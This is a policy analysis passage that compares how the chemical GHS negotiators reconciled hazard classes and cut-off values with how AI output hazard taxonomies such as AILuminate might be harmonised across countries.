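9. Laboratories may have to adapt their test methods.
10. Hazard communication must keep people safe while protecting confidential business information.

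American agencies set out a stricter version of the first principle in a 1992 policy paper. They wanted negotiators to adopt the most cautious approach found in any existing system, since no authority would accept less protection than it already gave. Lube expected the outcome to be stricter than the European rules of the time and to put warnings on more substances, though a few substances might lose theirs. The principle therefore seems to have protected the overall level of safety, but not every individual label.

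If every system has to change and none may protect people less, the easiest agreement is for each to adopt the others' stricter rules. For a chemical, this usually means an extra warning and some paperwork. For AI outputs, a filter built on the strictest definition of a class may block lawful speech, and a government that protects free expression could then argue that protection had fallen. AI negotiators would have to decide early whether the rule against reducing protection covers answers that a filter wrongly blocks, and they would find no guidance on this in the chemical text.

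Because every system had to change, no delegation could present its own rules as the finished product. Even the transport rules, which most UN members had already written into law, were open to amendment. But countries could leave some things alone. Lowe and McCall (2003), in *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)*, gave an American pesticide committee a list of these, including test methods, data requirements and the range of hazards covered. The slides were meant to prepare a domestic audience, so they may stress continuity, but all three items are consistent with the building-block approach. For AI, requiring every system to change would rule out the quickest route, which is to pick the fullest existing list and ask everyone else to adopt it.

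Authorities could accept existing data because most chemical data are measurements. In 2000, according to Lube, a substance that killed half of test animals at an oral dose of 257 mg per kilogram of body weight was classified as "toxic" in the United States, "harmful" in the European Union and "non-toxic" in India. All three could keep the same test result and use it to reclassify the substance.

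Many AI test results can't be reused in this way. When an AILuminate grader marks an answer unacceptable, that judgement rests on AILuminate's definitions, and nobody can convert it into a judgement under different ones. But other graders could grade the saved answer again, so an AI version of the principle would have to cover stored prompts and answers instead of scores, and testers would have to keep them in a form that other graders can use. Even then, prompts written for twelve hazard classes would give little evidence about a thirteenth.

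### The four drafting steps

The OECD set up an advisory group in 1994 that took each health or environmental effect through four steps:

1. The group analysed the existing systems, including their scientific basis, their rationale and how people used them.
2. It drafted a harmonised system with criteria for each category, and amended the draft after discussion.
3. It reached consensus on the revised draft or, if attempts at consensus failed, set out the disputed items as alternatives in a further revision.
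4. It submitted the final proposal to the OECD's Joint Meeting, which oversees the organisation's chemicals work, and then to the coordinating group.

The members named their papers after the steps, so a "Step 1 document" was a comparison of existing rules and a "Step 2 document" was a proposal. In 1998 the OECD published reviews of existing systems for five effects, including eye irritation and inherited genetic damage. Where the systems had no criteria for an effect, the group wrote its own.

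The ILO used the same procedure for labels, although the GHS chapter on labelling, the United Nations' *Hazard communication*, calls it a "3-step" procedure. By May 2000 the ILO's working group had narrowed down the options in a broad Step 2 document and was preparing a shorter "Step 2B" version for its next meeting.

Recording alternatives stops one disagreement from holding up everything else, though it doesn't settle the dispute. The transport committee handled aerosols similarly. European and American industry agreed on how to test them but not on the criteria or levels, and a meeting in December 1999 made no progress. By May 2000, aerosols were the only physical hazard still unsettled. The committee scheduled further talks while the other groups carried on, and the slides by Lowe and McCall list flammable aerosols among the agreed classes.

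### Criteria first, and who can change what

The American policy paper of 1992 also called for delegates to agree on criteria before discussing warnings. A label depends on the category, so if delegates chose a symbol before fixing the category's boundary, they might have to reconsider it when the boundary moved. The Forum set the deadline for labels three years after the deadline for criteria, and the ILO studied existing labels in the meantime.

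Regulators use classifications for more than labels, so the criteria were not a purely technical matter, even though they came first. If a law restricts every chemical in a category, delegates who widen the category also widen the restriction. Lube expected some chemicals to face new restrictions or bans as a result, and others to escape them. The American agencies therefore wanted negotiators to consider these other uses when setting the criteria. The same could happen with AI outputs if delegates agree on a broad class for testing and a legislature later attaches a reporting duty to it.

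Before negotiating any element, the agencies wanted to know whether each country's position rested on policy, regulation or statute. An agency can usually change a policy on its own, but changing a regulation requires a formal procedure, often with public consultation, and only a legislature can change a statute. A delegate who rejects a proposal may be unconvinced, in which case more argument might help. But a delegate who agrees with the proposal and has no power to accept it needs a longer transition or wording that fits the existing law. The State Department acknowledged that some US agencies might also need new legislation before they could adopt the system.

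Existing AI lists also vary in how easily they can be changed. MLCommons can rewrite an AILuminate class whenever its members agree, and a company can change its usage policy overnight. Chinese officials can revise a recommended standard more easily than the measures it supports. The EU can update its Code of Practice without reopening the AI Act, but changing the Act's definitions requires a legislative vote. In the United States, some rules on speech would also face limits under the constitution, a level of law that was not on the chemical negotiators' list.

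### The steps applied to hate

Hate is a good class to try the procedure on, because most of the lists include it under some name but define its limits differently.

The Step 1 document would compare the existing definitions in their original languages. For each list, it would give the characteristics covered, the instructions to graders, the authors' reasons and the legal standing of the text. It would record, for instance, that AILuminate and the Chinese standard differ over occupation. The drafters could add sample outputs, such as the joke about lawyers, and note how each list would treat them. The scientific basis would be the hardest part to write. A toxicologist can cite animal studies for a skin irritant, but the limits of a hate class come partly from research on harm and partly from law and history.

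The drafters would then write a Step 2 document with a single definition and criteria for each severity level. They might propose "content that demeans people, or urges others to harm or exclude them, because of a listed characteristic", and rank incitement to violence as the most severe. Governments, companies and civil society groups would comment, and the drafters would revise the document.

At Step 3 the delegates could perhaps agree on the definition and on characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, but not on occupation. The revised document would then show two alternatives, one that lists occupation and one that doesn't, and treat everything else as settled. This would be progress, because it would narrow an apparent disagreement about hate speech to a question about one item, and everyone could see which countries wanted it and why.

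Step 4 would produce a final proposal, but AI drafters have no international body to approve it. The OECD's drafters reported to a body that could approve criteria on behalf of its member governments. MLCommons can approve a hazard class for its own benchmark, and China's standards committee can approve one for a Chinese standard, but neither can approve one for the other. The proposal would remain a draft until governments choose a body to approve it on their behalf.

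The procedure would also be slow. The OECD's advisory group took about four years from its creation to its first approvals, and AI companies replace their models several times in that time. This may not matter much for hate, since a definition of demeaning text doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but a class for a new capability could be out of date before Step 3.

### What the negotiators already had

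Mary Frances Lowe, a US Environmental Protection Agency official who took part in the talks, later discussed their lessons in *Toward a Globally Harmonized System* (2003). The negotiation succeeded, and AI drafters should be careful about copying its methods without asking what else made it succeed.

The chemical negotiators could build on decades of earlier harmonisation. Two of the four major systems were already international. The European directive had harmonised the laws of twelve countries, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Classification and Labeling Systems for Chemicals* (2011), and the maritime code based on the UN transport rules applied in countries with 85% of the world's merchant tonnage. Countries already shared a classification for petrol, which travelled between them under one number (UN1203) and one hazard class (Class 3). The oil industry body Concawe gives this example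 in *Global harmonized system of hazard communication for chemicals*.

The GHS delegates also had standard tests. Laboratories around the world used the OECD's guidelines for chemical testing, so delegates could often agree on a measurement and argue only about where to set the boundaries between hazard categories. AI testers don't yet have comparable methods, so the drafters of an AI taxonomy would have to negotiate the tests and the boundaries at the same time.

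The choice of four major systems probably also made agreement easier. The Soviet-led trade bloc had its own classification system, which the ILO Encyclopaedia describes as significantly different in its scientific basis and test methods. It used exposure standards as one criterion for hazard. China's system was similar in concept to the bloc's. Neither was among the four, and the bloc had dissolved by the time the coordinating group began work in 1992. The negotiators looked at other countries' rules and found one compromise on acute toxicity in Japan's, but they did not have to give the most different system equal weight. An AI negotiation could hardly leave out China, whose list includes the classes that other governments would find hardest to accept.

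Even with these advantages, the chemical negotiators could not keep every organisation using one system. At the May 2000 meeting, Oberreuter reported that the secretariat of the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste, was developing its own criteria for chemical wastes, and that these differed significantly from the GHS criteria.

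## How were disputes over hazard classes settled, and would the method work for AI?

The chemical negotiators settled most disputes over hazard classes without making anyone give up a distinction they needed. They kept exposure out of the classification, split some classes into optional parts, and let each authority leave out what it did not need. These methods would be harder to apply to AI outputs, because the harm a text can do depends more on its setting, and because some countries would object to listing certain classes at all.

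### Classifying only intrinsic properties

During the negotiations, some participants asked whether whole sectors or products should be exempt. The coordinating group decided not to exempt any type of chemical completely, because workers make and transport every product on sale, even one that is safe in its final use. Authorities classify the chemical first, and consider how likely harm is only when they decide what labels or other steps a setting needs. A dispute about medicine labels therefore became a dispute about where to apply the system, and nobody had to reopen the drug's classification.

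The rule became looser over time. In the 2001 OECD text, classification refers "only" to hazards that arise from intrinsic properties. The tenth edition of the GHS uses "principally" instead, with a footnote that allows for factors such as pressure, temperature and the gases that some substances give off in water.

Nitrogen shows why the drafters needed the exception. It makes up most of the air and is neither flammable nor toxic. But a cylinder of compressed nitrogen can burst, so the GHS has a class for gases under pressure, even though the pressure comes from the compressor and not from the nitrogen. Nitrogen that leaks into a closed room can also suffocate people by displacing the oxygen. This hazard depends mostly on the room, and the drafters put it in an annex on hazards that do not lead to classification. The United Nations (2025) lists the annex's section on such gases among the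 amendments for the latest edition.

Even toxicity depends on who is exposed. The mildest category of acute toxicity exists for substances that are fairly safe for most people but may endanger especially vulnerable ones. And if a chemical harms rats through a mechanism that clearly doesn't matter in humans, the classifier disregards the effect under the OECD's rules. "Intrinsic" therefore means something like "true of this chemical and a human body". One classification can serve everybody because human bodies are similar enough, but readers of a text differ much more.

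### What "intrinsic" could mean for an AI output

A good argument that the rule fails for AI is that the harm from an output often depends on who receives it and where it is used. A woman's home address is harmless in a courier's delivery list but dangerous in an answer to the violent husband she has left. A program that looks for open ports can be used for routine maintenance on the user's own network or to prepare an attack on someone else's. When an AI system acts through tools, the same delete command may remove old test files on one computer and destroy patient records on another.

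The usual reply is that drafters can define a class by its content and leave the consequences to local law. Petrol is highly flammable everywhere, but shops in almost every town sell it because classifying a chemical doesn't ban it. Similarly, a grader could class the woman's address as private no matter who asked for it. The law, or the company running the system, would then determine whether a courier's assistant may show it.

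AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, already works partly like this. Ghosh and colleagues explain that its taxonomy covers hazardous content and is not a tool for assessing the risk of actual harm. Graders judge the answer rather than the prompt and set aside their own beliefs. But the guidance lets some context back in:

- graders may use the prompt to work out what the user intends;
- general information that anyone could find is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent;
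- a character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, although the chatbot itself may not;
- hateful views may appear in educational material, such as a history lesson.

These exceptions are like the GHS footnote on pressure. They are few, the drafters wrote them down, and a grader can apply them from the conversation alone. This suggests defining a property of an output as intrinsic if a grader can establish it from the output, the conversation that produced it and public facts, without knowing who will read the output.

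Most of AILuminate's classes would pass this test. Defamation does, because a grader can check whether a claim is false and whether its subject is alive. (The definition has a gap, though. A damaging falsehood about a living person is unacceptable and one about somebody dead for at least 25 years is acceptable, but neither rule covers a person who died ten years ago.)

Classes whose limits depend on the law do worse. AILuminate's class for nonviolent crimes includes "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances", so advice on growing cannabis would fall within it in some countries but not others. The benchmark treats all locales the same way, so graders need a single answer even though laws differ. Drafters could avoid the problem by describing the content, for instance as "instructions for growing cannabis", and letting each country decide whether it is unlawful. This wouldn't work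 for copyright because the law itself creates the hazard, and the same passage may be protected in one country and free to copy in another.

Actions that an AI system takes through tools are also difficult to classify, since the conversation may not show what was in a folder the system deleted. Chemists test whether a solid gives off flammable gas in water by adding water under set conditions. AI testers could similarly set up a simulated computer with known files and classify what the system does there. The results would be comparable between laboratories but might not predict what the system does on a real hospital's computers.

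The reply also depends on classifying an output being separate from blocking it. Engineers usually set AI filters to block whatever falls in a class, so a broad class defined by content becomes a broad ban. Before negotiators copied the chemical rule, they would have to agree that an output can belong to a class and still reach the user.

### Splitting a class so that everyone keeps their distinctions

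Transport officials sorted skin-corrosive chemicals into three groups by how quickly they destroy skin, while other authorities wanted only one group. The OECD's drafters adopted a single category and let any authority that wanted more detail divide it into up to three subcategories, modelled on the transport groups:

| Subcategory | Exposure that destroys skin in the test |
|---|---|
| 1A | Up to 3 minutes |
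| 1B | More than 3 minutes, up to 1 hour |
| 1C | More than 1 hour, up to 4 hours |

A transport official puts an acid that destroys skin after half an hour in Category 1B, while an authority that doesn't subdivide Category 1 uses the same test and puts it in Category 1. For milder effects on skin, the drafters similarly added a "mild irritant" category that some authorities, such as those regulating pesticides, could use.

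The GHS subdivides carcinogens according to the evidence. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in humans, largely from human evidence, and 1B is for those presumed to do so, largely from animal evidence. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens. An authority may merge 1A and 1B, but it must call the result "Category 1" or "1A/B". It may not merge categories in a way that renumbers the others, so "Category 2" means a suspected carcinogen everywhere.

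Merging subcategories loses information. Anyone can turn 1B into 1, but recovering 1B from 1 requires the original data. The system therefore works best when the first person to classify a chemical records the most specific subcategory, even if local law doesn't require it.

Splitting hazard classes looks promising for AI outputs because many disputes are about one part of a class, such as whether hate includes attacks on people for their occupation. Drafters could divide a class for demeaning content by the characteristic it targets, and each body could then count only the parts it recognises.

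But the corrosion subcategories divide a single scale, time, so every corrosive fits exactly one of them. A sneer at foreign cleaners targets both nationality and occupation. If the drafters added a subcategory for every combination, the list would grow long, as the AIR 2024 taxonomy did. Labels that graders can combine would suit such content better than mutually exclusive subcategories.

### Building blocks in transport and EU law

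Under the building-block approach, an authority that adopts part of a class must keep the agreed boundaries and include every more severe category. Acute toxicity shows how this works in practice. The categories depend on the dose that kills half of a group of test animals:

| Category | Lethal oral dose, mg per kg of body weight | UN transport rules | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Yes | Yes |
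| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | No | No |

The transport column follows the ILO draft of 2001, and the EU column follows the legal text in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*. Labelling requirements differ even when nobody disputes which category a substance is in. A substance with a lethal dose of 1,000 mg/kg can travel by sea without a toxicity label and then need one in a European factory. At 3,000 mg/kg, it needs no toxicity label in either setting but would need one in a country that has adopted Category 5.

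An authority that leaves out a category may not fill the gap in its own way. The ILO's group wrote that if the transport rules were extended to the milder categories, they should use the GHS labels for them. The rule that adopted categories must form an unbroken sequence has a few exceptions. For instance, an authority can adopt the category for harm through breast milk independently of the others, because it isn't a step on the scale of severity. Such details took time to work out, and the 2007 edition added guidance on how to interpret the approach (United Nations, 2011).

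The disadvantage is that a missing warning becomes ambiguous. A European buyer who sees no toxicity label can't tell whether the substance is harmless or falls in Category 5. Similarly, if a country left out the AI hazard class for election information, a model that passed every test there might still be hazardous in that class. An AI version should therefore require each authority to publish a list of the classes it has left out.

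Drafters of an AI taxonomy would also have to decide whether any class is compulsory. An authority adopting the GHS may in principle leave out any class. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, present AILuminate's physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum for all models in all regions. A compulsory core would protect users in countries with weak regulators, but negotiators would have to agree on what belongs in it.

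### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material should be the easiest class to agree on, since almost every government bans it. INTERPOL maintains a "Baseline" list of digital signatures for material that would be illegal in any country. According to *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024), the child must be real and must not have passed the first signs of puberty, and the material must either show the child involved in or witnessing sexual activity or focus on the child's sexual areas.

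The word "real" matters for AI, because it excludes an image that a model has invented. The part of the class on which police forces agree most firmly therefore doesn't cover wholly synthetic outputs, and AI negotiators would have to start where national laws differ. Kuo and Raidma compared the laws of 61 countries:

| Sexual material showing | Illegal | Not illegal | Depends on context | No information |
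|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minor who looks like an adult | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A minor, in realistic images | 55 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A minor, in drawings or other art | 44 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| A minor, in digitally generated form | 40 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| An adult who looks like a minor | 27 | 23 | 2 | 9 |

Much of this information came from the national hotlines, and the American entries date from 2020. Some of the countries in the first two columns also attach conditions. The Netherlands, for example, bans a drawing only if it is a realistic representation of a child. The figure for digitally generated material is lower than the one for drawings, but this may only be because of the ten missing answers.

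The unanimous row doesn't help with synthetic images because an invented person has no actual age, so a class for AI outputs can use only apparent age. Realistic images, which 55 countries ban, come closest to a common core.

INHOPE is an association of hotlines that handle public reports of this material, with 57 members in 52 countries according to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*. It deals with the differences through its Universal Classification Schema, a set of shared labels. An expert group began work in 2022 by looking for the characteristics that recur in laws around the world, and INHOPE launched the schema in March 2023, as Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification* recounts. INHOPE's *What is the Universal Classification Schema?* describes how the labels connect to national law:

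1. Analysts label material by its characteristics, without deciding whether it is legal.
2. They build up a set of examples that covers every possible combination of labels.
3. Hotlines and police in each country classify the same examples under their own law.
4. The results show how each country's legal classes correspond to the labels.

According to Kuo and Raidma's figures, a drawing could be illegal in Ireland and legal in Finland. Analysts in both countries could still give it the same labels, and the mapping would show whether it is legal in each. This is looser than the GHS, under which a chemical authority must use the common boundaries or leave the category out. INHOPE's members share only the description and keep their own boundaries. Governments therefore give up less, and when a law changes, only the mapping has to be updated. Such changes are likely, since Digital Policy Alert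 reports that UNICEF called on governments on 4 February 2026 to criminalise sexualised deepfakes of children.

The schema has been slow to spread. In March 2024, INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema* described plans to add the labels to ICCAM, the platform where hotlines exchange reports, by mid-2024. The complete set of examples was due by the end of the year, and an automatic check of legality in every member country would come later. INHOPE (2026) announced the third version of ICCAM in April, with the labels optional for analysts and shortcuts that hotlines could set up for their national systems. In July, INHOPE (2026) began an 18-month project to add training and at least 50,000 annotations. If a shared description takes this long for a class that nearly everyone condemns, AI negotiators should expect slower progress on other classes.

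### Hate speech

The Council of Europe faced a similar problem when it drafted its Convention on Cybercrime. European governments wanted the treaty to cover racist websites, but the United States resisted because its constitution protects free speech. According to a press report reposted by Melon Farmers, a website about censorship, the Council moved the subject to a side agreement so that the dispute would not delay the treaty. The side agreement became the *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003). CircleID's *Trump’s Tweets Flouting the Cybercrime Treaty Curbs on Racist and Xenophobic Incitement* (2018) reports that by July 2018 the convention had 60 parties and the protocol had 30, and that the United States had joined only the convention.

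Countries could also decline part of the protocol. WIPO's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* reproduces Croatia's reservation of the right not to make some of the listed conduct a crime. Countries could therefore leave out all or part of the protocol, much as they can leave out a whole GHS class or some of its categories.

This is fairly good evidence that negotiators can make a speech class optional and still get an agreement. But making the class optional didn't make it any clearer. FindLaw's legal commentary *Can Europe Block Racist Websites From Its Borders?* called the protocol vague and warned that enforcing it would chill political speech. The Council of Europe's factsheet *Protocol on xenophobia and racism* says only that the protocol isn't meant to affect established national principles on free expression.

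Adopting a taxonomy commits a government to less than passing a criminal law does, because an American tester can label a text as racist without anybody banning it. INHOPE's method would probably suit hate speech better than categories ranked by severity. Suppose a chatbot writes a story in which a landlord insults his tenants for their religion. Graders could label it as demeaning, aimed at religion, and fictional. AILuminate would accept it under the exception for stories, while a stricter system could use the same labels and count it as hate. The targeted characteristics have no order of severity, so an authority could select each one separately, as it can with the GHS category for harm through breast milk.

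Even with the labels, two graders may disagree over whether a joke demeans anyone, and a label for fiction would make it easy for users to disguise hateful text as a story.

### Criticism of the state

The Chinese standard's entries on undermining the state have no counterpart in the other lists compared earlier, and American law protects most political speech.

Drafters could narrow the dispute by defining the content more precisely. Calls to murder officials already fall within AILuminate's class for violent crimes, so they need no separate political class. That leaves peaceful material, such as a call for a region's independence, an insult to a president or an attack on a government's policy. Subdividing the class can't settle whether any of this material is a hazard.

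The building-block approach would make the class optional, but opponents of censorship still have strong reasons to object to it. A government that wanted a company to block dissent could point to an international list that treats dissent as a hazard. Companies that built and tested a filter for one country could easily switch it on in another.

An optional class may also not stay optional. The cybercrime protocol binds only the countries that join it, but Angus Macdonald, a Council of Europe spokesman, said the Council hoped that every party to the main treaty, including the United States, would respect it and that countries would take down racist material aimed at audiences abroad. The GHS guidance encourages every country to use the same categories within each sector. If AI drafters copied that guidance, they would be encouraging every government to adopt a class for political dissent.

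Supporters of an optional class can reply that classifying a text doesn't mean condemning it, and that drafters could leave out the sentence about identical sets. A shared class would also let researchers measure how often models refuse to criticise each government, which critics of censorship would want to know. That measurement would be useful, but researchers could make it with a label that isn't on a list of hazards, and putting the label on such a list means taking a side.

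The opposite objection is that leaving out subversion imposes one region's values on everyone else. A shared list would probably include hate speech and pornography, and some countries protect a good deal of both, so the drafters couldn't claim to list only what every country bans. A Chinese delegate could fairly ask why American objections should keep subversion off the list when they don't keep hate speech off it.

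One answer comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit incitement to national, racial or religious hatred but doesn't require them to prohibit criticism of a government. This gives drafters a reason for treating the two differently that isn't simply American or European. But the covenant also allows limits on speech to protect national security and public order. China has signed it without ratifying it, and the United States ratified it with a reservation on the hatred clause, so neither government is likely to accept it as settling the question.

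A country can also keep a class that the shared list omits. The ILO's draft allowed authorities to require extra information on chemical labels outside the harmonised elements. An AI taxonomy could similarly let governments register national additions under their own names. Chinese regulators could keep testing for subversion, but they could not present that class as an international standard, and a developer would know which government had asked for it.

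Drafters could combine this with neutral topic labels, such as "calls for a region's independence", kept in an index separate from the hazards. Researchers could then compare refusals across countries without any government having to agree that peaceful criticism is dangerous. This would probably answer both objections more fully than making the class optional or leaving the subject out. A government could still use the labels to train a filter.

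## How did negotiators reconcile conflicting cut-off values?

The GHS negotiators easily agreed that poisons belonged on a shared list, because all four major systems already covered them. They found it harder to agree on cut-off values. The systems drew the line between "toxic" and merely "harmful" at different doses, and they differed on how inflamed a rabbit's skin had to be before a substance counted as an irritant.

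A swallowed poison's category depends on its *LD50*, the dose that kills 50% of test animals, usually rats. For example, if the LD50 is 40 mg/kg and each 250-gram rat in a group swallows 10 mg, about half will die. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. The LD50 measures only *acute* toxicity, which the United Nations' *Draft GHS* (2002) defines as harm from a single dose, from several doses within 24 hours, or from breathing a substance for four hours.

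### The older limits

The European Commission's *General Classification and Labelling Requirements for Dangerous Substances and Preparations* gives the EU's older limits, and a schedule to British regulations, *Characteristic Properties of Dangerous Substances*, gives the same ones. The United States appears to have used 50 mg/kg for its most toxic band. The State Department wrote in 1997 that one existing scheme used 25 mg/kg for this band and two others used 50, but it didn't name them. Sources usually give the next American limit as 500 mg/kg. This is consistent with Lube's example of a substance with an LD50 of 257 mg/kg that was "toxic" in the United States but only "harmful" in the EU, though the example shows only that the limit was above 257.

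| Scheme | Upper limit of each band, mg/kg (swallowed) |
|---|---|
| Older EU rules | 25 (very toxic), 200 (toxic), 2,000 (harmful) |
| Older US rules | 50 (highly toxic), probably 500 (toxic) |
| Older UN transport rules | 5 (most dangerous group) |
| GHS | 5, 50, 300, 2,000, 5,000 (Categories 1 to 5) |

The EU's own rules also conflicted. A copy of its old pesticide directive on the legal website Lexploria gives LD50 limits of 5, 50 and 500 mg/kg for solids, but 25 and 200 mg/kg for the two most toxic bands of liquids. A pesticide with an LD50 of 100 mg/kg was therefore "harmful" as a solid but "toxic" as a liquid.

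The European rules also let laboratories classify a substance without measuring its LD50. In the fixed dose method, a laboratory gives rats 5, 50, 500 or 2,000 mg/kg and looks for severe signs of poisoning instead of trying to kill half of them. A substance was "toxic" if every rat survived 5 mg/kg but was clearly ill, and "harmful" if this happened at 50 mg/kg. Negotiators who moved a cut-off might therefore also have to change the test doses.

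### Taking the most protective value

When cut-off values conflicted, the American agencies' rule was to adopt the most cautious existing approach. Their 1992 policy paper gave the example of the "highly toxic" group, which gets the strongest warning. Under the rule, delegates should choose a limit of 50 mg/kg over one of 25, because the higher limit puts more chemicals in that group.

In the GHS, Category 2 for oral toxicity goes up to 50 mg/kg and has the same label wording as Category 1, "Fatal if swallowed". Category 1 has its own limit, which mainly transport officials had used before, so they could keep their distinction.

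The rule doesn't explain the next limit, 300 mg/kg. If the older limits were 200 in the EU and 500 in the United States, the most protective choice was 500. The effect is clear from three substances:

| LD50, mg/kg | Older EU rules | Older US rules, if the limit was 500 | GHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Toxic | Highly toxic | Category 2, "Fatal if swallowed" |
| 250 | Harmful | Toxic | Category 3, "Toxic if swallowed" |
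| 400 | Harmful | Toxic | Category 4, "Harmful if swallowed" |

The substance at 250 mg/kg gets a stronger warning than before in Europe and keeps its old description in the United States. The substance at 400 mg/kg keeps its old description in Europe and gets a weaker one in the United States. The transport rules, which leave out the milder categories, require a toxicity label for the first two substances but not for the third.

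The OECD explains where the 5 mg/kg limit came from and why the mildest category exists, but gives no reason for the 300 mg/kg limit, saying only that the five categories accommodate the needs of existing systems. Convenience in testing is an unlikely reason, since 300 was not one of the European fixed doses. The number looks like a compromise between the two older limits, 200 and 500, but that is a guess from the numbers. In proportional terms, 300 is roughly halfway between them, since it is 1.5 times 200, and 500 is about 1.7 times 300.

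The new cut-off values probably kept to the principle that harmonising must not reduce protection, at least for the system as a whole. OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria*, which sets out the current American workplace rules, classifies substances up to 2,000 mg/kg. If the older workplace rules stopped at 500 mg/kg, American workers got weaker warnings for substances between 300 and 500 mg/kg but new warnings for those between 500 and 2,000 mg/kg. A worker who handled only a substance at 400 mg/kg would still be worse off.

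European limits for skin contact changed more. The older rules classed a substance as toxic on the skin if its LD50 was above 50 and up to 400 mg/kg, and as harmful if it was above 400 and up to 2,000 mg/kg. GHS Category 3, also labelled "toxic", covers 200 to 1,000 mg/kg, so a substance with a skin LD50 of 600 mg/kg moved up from "harmful" to "toxic".

The negotiators tried not to encourage more animal tests for the mildest category, Category 5. The OECD discourages testing at Category 5 doses. A classifier can instead use reports of poisoning in people, or any death among animals tested at Category 4 doses. Experts may also count signs of illness in those animals, except for diarrhoea, raised fur or an ungroomed appearance. OSHA and the EU both leave Category 5 out.

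### Matching the share of positive results

Skin irritation has no natural equivalent of a lethal dose. A laboratory applies the substance to rabbits' skin for up to four hours, then grades redness and swelling separately after 24, 48 and 72 hours. The highest grade is 4. Under the older European rules, a substance tested on three animals counted as an irritant if at least two of them had an average grade of 2 or more for either effect.

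The OECD's drafters wanted a criterion near the middle of the existing systems, judged by the share of substances that would test positive. They started from the European rule and added a provision that a very strong reaction in a single animal could be enough to classify a substance. Because this would have classified more substances, they raised the required average from 2.0 to 2.3 to compensate and to make room for an optional "mild irritant" category.

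This was a bigger change than it looks. The grades are whole numbers, so the average of three readings goes up in steps of a third. An animal with grades of 2, 2 and 2 meets the old criterion, but it needs one more point over the three days, such as grades of 2, 2 and 3, to meet the new one. In the OECD's set of test data, this one-point difference reduced the share of positive substances from 59% to 34%, so about two-fifths of the substances that met the old criterion failed the new one.

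The 34% figure is too low for the system as a whole, presumably because it leaves out substances that qualify through the added criterion. The OECD wrote that the true share would "definitely be higher" and closer to the European one, but did not know the exact figure. Another 34% fell in the mild category, with averages from 1.5 to 2.3. An authority that uses both categories would thus classify 68% of the set, which is more than under the old European rule, while one that uses only the main category would probably classify fewer than under that rule.

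The drafters also compared the shares for eye irritation and expected the new criteria to classify somewhat more substances than the EU's rules but fewer than the American and Canadian ones.

This method appeals to negotiators because nobody has to prove how much irritation is too much. They need only a set of test results that everyone accepts, so the method might also help with AI outputs, where people have no agreed scale of harm. But two systems could each classify 40% of a set and still disagree about most of the substances in it. The OECD also warned that the share classified varies considerably with the materials tested, so a set with many strong detergents would produce a different result from one with many vegetable oils. And if all the older systems were too lenient, a criterion in the middle of them would be too lenient as well.

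### Classifying a mixture

Most products are mixtures, and testing every recipe would use a great many animals. For most health hazards, the classifier therefore works through three steps:

1. If there are test data for the whole mixture, use them.
2. If not, compare it with similar mixtures that laboratories have tested.
3. If the comparison isn't possible, calculate the hazard from the ingredients.

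The comparisons follow fixed rules. If a manufacturer dilutes a mixture that has an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg with an equal volume of water, the classifier can treat the new LD50 as 2,000 mg/kg. A new batch of the same product keeps its classification unless there is reason to think its toxicity has changed. If two tested mixtures with the same ingredients are in the same category, a third with concentrations between theirs also goes in that category.

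The calculation for acute toxicity uses an *acute toxicity estimate* (ATE) for each ingredient, which is its LD50 where one is available:

100 / ATEmix = sum of (Ci / ATEi)

Here Ci is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture. Each term measures how much of a lethal dose that ingredient contributes, and the formula assumes that these contributions add up. Suppose a cleaning fluid contains 10% of an ingredient with an LD50 of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is not acutely toxic. The sum is 10/100, or 0.1, and dividing 100 by 0.1 gives an ATE of 1,000 mg/kg. The fluid therefore belongs in Category 4, even though the ingredient alone is in Category 3. The fluid would reach Category 3 if the ingredient made up about a third of it.

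The older European rules for mixtures used percentage limits instead. *Exemptions to test methods of Annex V* (2003) describes how a classifier compared each ingredient's concentration with the substance's own limit, if it had one, or otherwise with a limit based on its classification. Two "toxic" ingredients with LD50s of 30 and 190 mg/kg could therefore have the same limit, whereas the GHS formula gives the more toxic one over six times as much weight at the same concentration.

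When a manufacturer knows an ingredient's category but not its LD50, the United Nations draft supplies a cautious substitute value, such as 100 mg/kg for Category 3. A mixture with 40% of an ingredient whose true LD50 is 250 mg/kg, and nothing else toxic, has an acute toxicity estimate (ATE) of 625 mg/kg and belongs in Category 4. Using the substitute value lowers the ATE to 250 mg/kg and puts the mixture in the more hazardous Category 3, which gives the manufacturer a reason to ask the supplier for better data.

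If nothing is known about an ingredient that makes up 1% or more of the mixture, the classifier uses the known ingredients and states how much of the mixture has unknown toxicity. When the unknown ingredients together exceed 10%, the classifier also subtracts their percentage from the 100 in the formula. If 75% of the cleaning fluid were unknown, the formula would use 25 instead of 100 and give an ATE of 250 mg/kg, which is in Category 3. In effect, this treats the unknown part as equally toxic to the known part.

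Classifiers can usually ignore ingredients below 1% unless there is reason to think they matter. Half a percent of a poison with an LD50 of 1 mg/kg is enough to put an otherwise harmless mixture in Category 3.

The formula would be wrong if two ingredients made each other more or less toxic. The rules lean towards caution when evidence is limited. Classifiers must consider any available information that ingredients make each other more toxic, but they need sufficient data to lower a category because ingredients make each other less toxic.

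For damage to the skin, classifiers add up percentages instead of lethal doses. A mixture with 3% of one corrosive ingredient and 3% of another counts as corrosive because the total exceeds the 5% limit. Adding percentages doesn't work well for strong acids and alkalis, which can be corrosive at less than 1%, so the OECD recommends using the mixture's pH instead.

### Two cut-offs for one ingredient

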